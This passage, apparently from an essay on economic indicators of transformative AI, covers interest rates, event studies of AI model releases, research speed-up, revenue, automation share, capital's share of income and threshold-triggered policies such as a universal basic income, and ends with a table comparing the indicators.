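| 100% | 21.3% |

If growth jumps, people will be so rich by year 30 that a dollar paid then will be worth almost nothing to them. Nearly all of a 30-year bond's value today therefore comes from the case in which growth stays ordinary. A 10% chance of the jump lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which raises its annual yield by only about a third of a percentage point.

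The Ramsey rule has exceptions. Chow and colleagues note that rates might not respond if people judge their consumption against everyone else's, because nobody gets ahead when everyone becomes richer at once. Uncertainty can push rates down, since people who fear losing out have a reason to save. New goods can also keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The exception for new goods is a particular problem because, in Trammell's examples, new goods could also keep measured GDP growth slow, so interest rates and GDP could both fail to show the same explosion.

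In some models, faster growth lowers the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract for one such model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This could happen if the gains went to shareholders while the people who set the price of safe bonds expected to consume less. By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) has interest rates of about 35% once growth reaches 30%. Whether faster growth raises or lowers interest rates seems to depend on who receives the new income and who buys the bonds.

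### What rates have done

Real rates have risen a great deal since the argument first appeared. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds (TIPS) rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.91% in July 2026 (Richter 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). By November 23 it was 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). At an auction on November 19, the ten-year real yield was 2.903%, the highest since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen* 2026).

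In the table, a yield of about 3.2% corresponds to a 30% chance of explosive growth. The same rule gives the same yield if investors are certain that consumption per person will grow an ordinary 2.2% a year, so the level of the yield can't show which they believe.

Several ordinary causes could explain the rise. Richter points to inflation fears, government debt and the end of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, which had pushed yields down during the pandemic. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows real yields jumping after the tariff announcements of April 2025 and again after the war between the United States and Iran began. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose a quarter of a percentage point in four trading days, which *US-Anleihen* (2026) attributes to expected increases in the Federal Reserve's policy rate. The ten-year real yield was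 4.41% in January 2000, during the internet boom, and explosive growth didn't follow.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a revised version of their 2025 paper, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tried to isolate the effect of AI by examining the days around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner. Under the Ramsey rule, yields would instead rise if investors welcomed faster progress.

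Under a simple model, the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which expected growth could have risen. Wealthy savers might receive most of the gains from AI and put them into bonds, or faster growth might make government debt safer. They think their data can't show which explanation is right.

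Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields moved in one direction after releases of closed models and in the opposite direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The combined effect of all releases may therefore be smaller than the results for closed models suggest.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked whether AI news could explain the rise in r*, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of r* have risen about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the changes in r* during three-day windows around AI releases and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Fiscal news explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve's meetings explained none of it. They call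 the increase a puzzle. Investors can also get AI news on other days, so the study doesn't prove that AI had no effect, but it gives no support to reading the rise as a forecast of explosive growth.

Federal Reserve officials also disagree about the direction of the effect. Christensen and Rudebusch report that Michael Barr, a governor, modestly raised his estimate of r* because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

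Interest rates are a useful signal because markets update them every day and investors lose money if they are wrong. But a rise of one or two percentage points has too many possible causes. A long-term real yield near 10%, with no fear of default, would be hard to explain by ordinary causes. In the simple calculation, though, yields would reach that level only once investors put the chance of explosive growth at about 90%, and by then other evidence would probably have convinced them.

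### Signals from the AI sector

The earliest sign might be faster AI research, because laboratories can use a new system before they sell it. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses than it would if researchers worked without AI. It is easy to confuse with faster coding, which is only one part of research. If coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes coding five times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.68 of the original time, so research is only about 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would make research only about 1.7 times faster, because people would still have to design experiments and wait for computers to run them.

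Outsiders can rarely check a laboratory's claims about its own speed-up. Measures such as lines of code, or the time staff feel they have saved, are likely to produce false alarms. Outsiders could also miss a real change, because a laboratory might double its speed and tell nobody. Even a large speed-up might not lead to faster economic growth, since regulation, a shortage of robots or harder research problems could still hold growth back.

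Revenue is easier to verify and shows what customers will pay for. It can also rise long before AI is large enough to affect GDP, as the figures for 2025 and 2026 show. A forecaster can extrapolate it to a level at which AI would have to be doing a substantial part of the world's work. If the industry's revenue starts at $100 billion, it reaches $10 trillion in a little over four years if it triples every year, and in nearly seven if it doubles. The extrapolation doesn't account for whether customers will want to buy that much, so it works best as a schedule to compare with later figures. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, used revenue in roughly this way in its 2025 scenario AI 2027, which includes revenue for an imaginary leading company that readers can compare with real companies' accounts.

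Revenue misses growth in AI work when falling prices cancel it out, and it misses AI systems that a laboratory keeps for its own use. It can give a false alarm when businesses pay for experiments that they later abandon, or when AI companies mostly sell to one another.

The share of tasks that machines perform would show how close the economy was to full automation, and a survey could detect a rise in that share well before output grew much. In Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links, σ measures how easily tasks can replace one another. If σ is 0.3, unlimited productivity in tasks that make up half of GDP raises output by only 35%. Output rises 2.7-fold if those tasks make up 90% of GDP, and about sevenfold if they make up 99%.

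The difficulty is deciding what counts as a task. Drafting a contract could be one task or ten, and researchers could weight tasks by hours or by wages. New tasks also keep appearing. Machines now do most of what farm workers did in 1800, so a survey that still used a task list from 1800 would show extensive automation, even though growth never became explosive. A useful survey would have to update its list and record what machines do as well as what they could do.

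Capital's share of income is the part of national income that goes to owners of machines, buildings and other property instead of workers. It should approach 100% under full automation, if people no longer earn wages. Before then it could rise or fall. It rises as machines take over more tasks, but falling machine prices lower it when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, which is why the spread of computers did not keep raising their share of income. High oil prices, rising rents and monopoly profits can raise capital's share without any automation.

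Capital's share measures how income is divided between capital and workers, so it shows neither the size of the economy nor whether workers are poorer. Suppose capital's share rises from 42%, its recent level in American private business, to 80%, so that workers' share falls from 58% to 20%. Total wages would be 31% lower if output had doubled, but 38% higher if it had quadrupled.

### Policies that take effect at a threshold

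Governments may not have time to pass new laws during a fast transition. In his 2025 post, Trammell suggested that they could agree in advance on policies that take effect when a chosen economic index passes a set threshold. His example is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which would start to grow if capital's share of income passed 80%. People who expect mass automation could support the law now, and so could people who doubt it, since they would expect it to cost almost nothing.

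Trammell applies the same idea to AI regulation. Lawmakers can already make rules depend on features of an AI model, as President Biden's executive order and a California bill proposed to do. He thinks economic indices could track some consequences of AI more directly, but warns that a badly chosen index might not.

The capital-share trigger shows how hard the choice is. If output quadrupled while the share rose to 80%, payments would begin even though total wages had risen. If workers lost a third of their income while the share rose only to 70%, payments would not begin. A policy could instead start with small payments at 50% and increase them gradually, so that a small error in the statistics would not switch the whole programme on or off. Lawmakers could also require a second condition, such as falling total wages.

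Timing and manipulation are problems for any index. Statisticians publish income figures after a delay and sometimes revise them heavily, as Ireland's 2015 accounts showed. People who expect to gain or lose from a policy can also try to move the index. Owner-managers, for example, can often choose whether to take income as wages or profits. A trigger for income support could reasonably use a late but audited figure, because governments can make back payments. Rules meant to prevent an irreversible accident need an earlier indicator, such as the research speed-up, even though it is harder to verify.

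### Comparing the candidates

| Variable | Question it answers | Likely timing | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL and interest rates combined | How much better is life? | Decades later, given current data | Greater fear of death; wrong interest rate | Changes smaller than the errors in the data |
| Jones and Klenow's index | How do consumption, leisure, inequality and lifespan compare? | About the same time as GDP, or later | Errors in real consumption | Benefits of new goods |
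| Energy use | How large is the physical economy? | Late if AI starts small | Waste of cheap energy | Software progress and better efficiency |
| Industrial output | How much are factories making? | During the building boom | Ordinary construction booms | New materials; growth in services |
| Machine reproduction time | How fast could physical production grow? | Before the boom, if anyone measures it | Robot factories that depend on human suppliers | Growth that needs few new machines |
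| Long-term real interest rates | What do investors expect? | Possibly years ahead | Debt, war, monetary policy, fear of catastrophe | Small probabilities; new goods; gains that go to a few savers |
| AI research speed-up | Is AI accelerating its own development? | Probably the earliest | Faster coding without faster research | Secret progress |
| AI revenue | How much will customers pay for AI? | Before GDP | Failed experiments; double counting | Falling prices; systems used only in-house |
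| Share of tasks automated | How close is full automation? | Before GDP if weak links matter | Outdated task lists | New abilities that the survey doesn't cover |
| Capital's share of income | Who receives the income? | Late | Oil prices, rents, monopoly profits | Automation that makes machines cheap |
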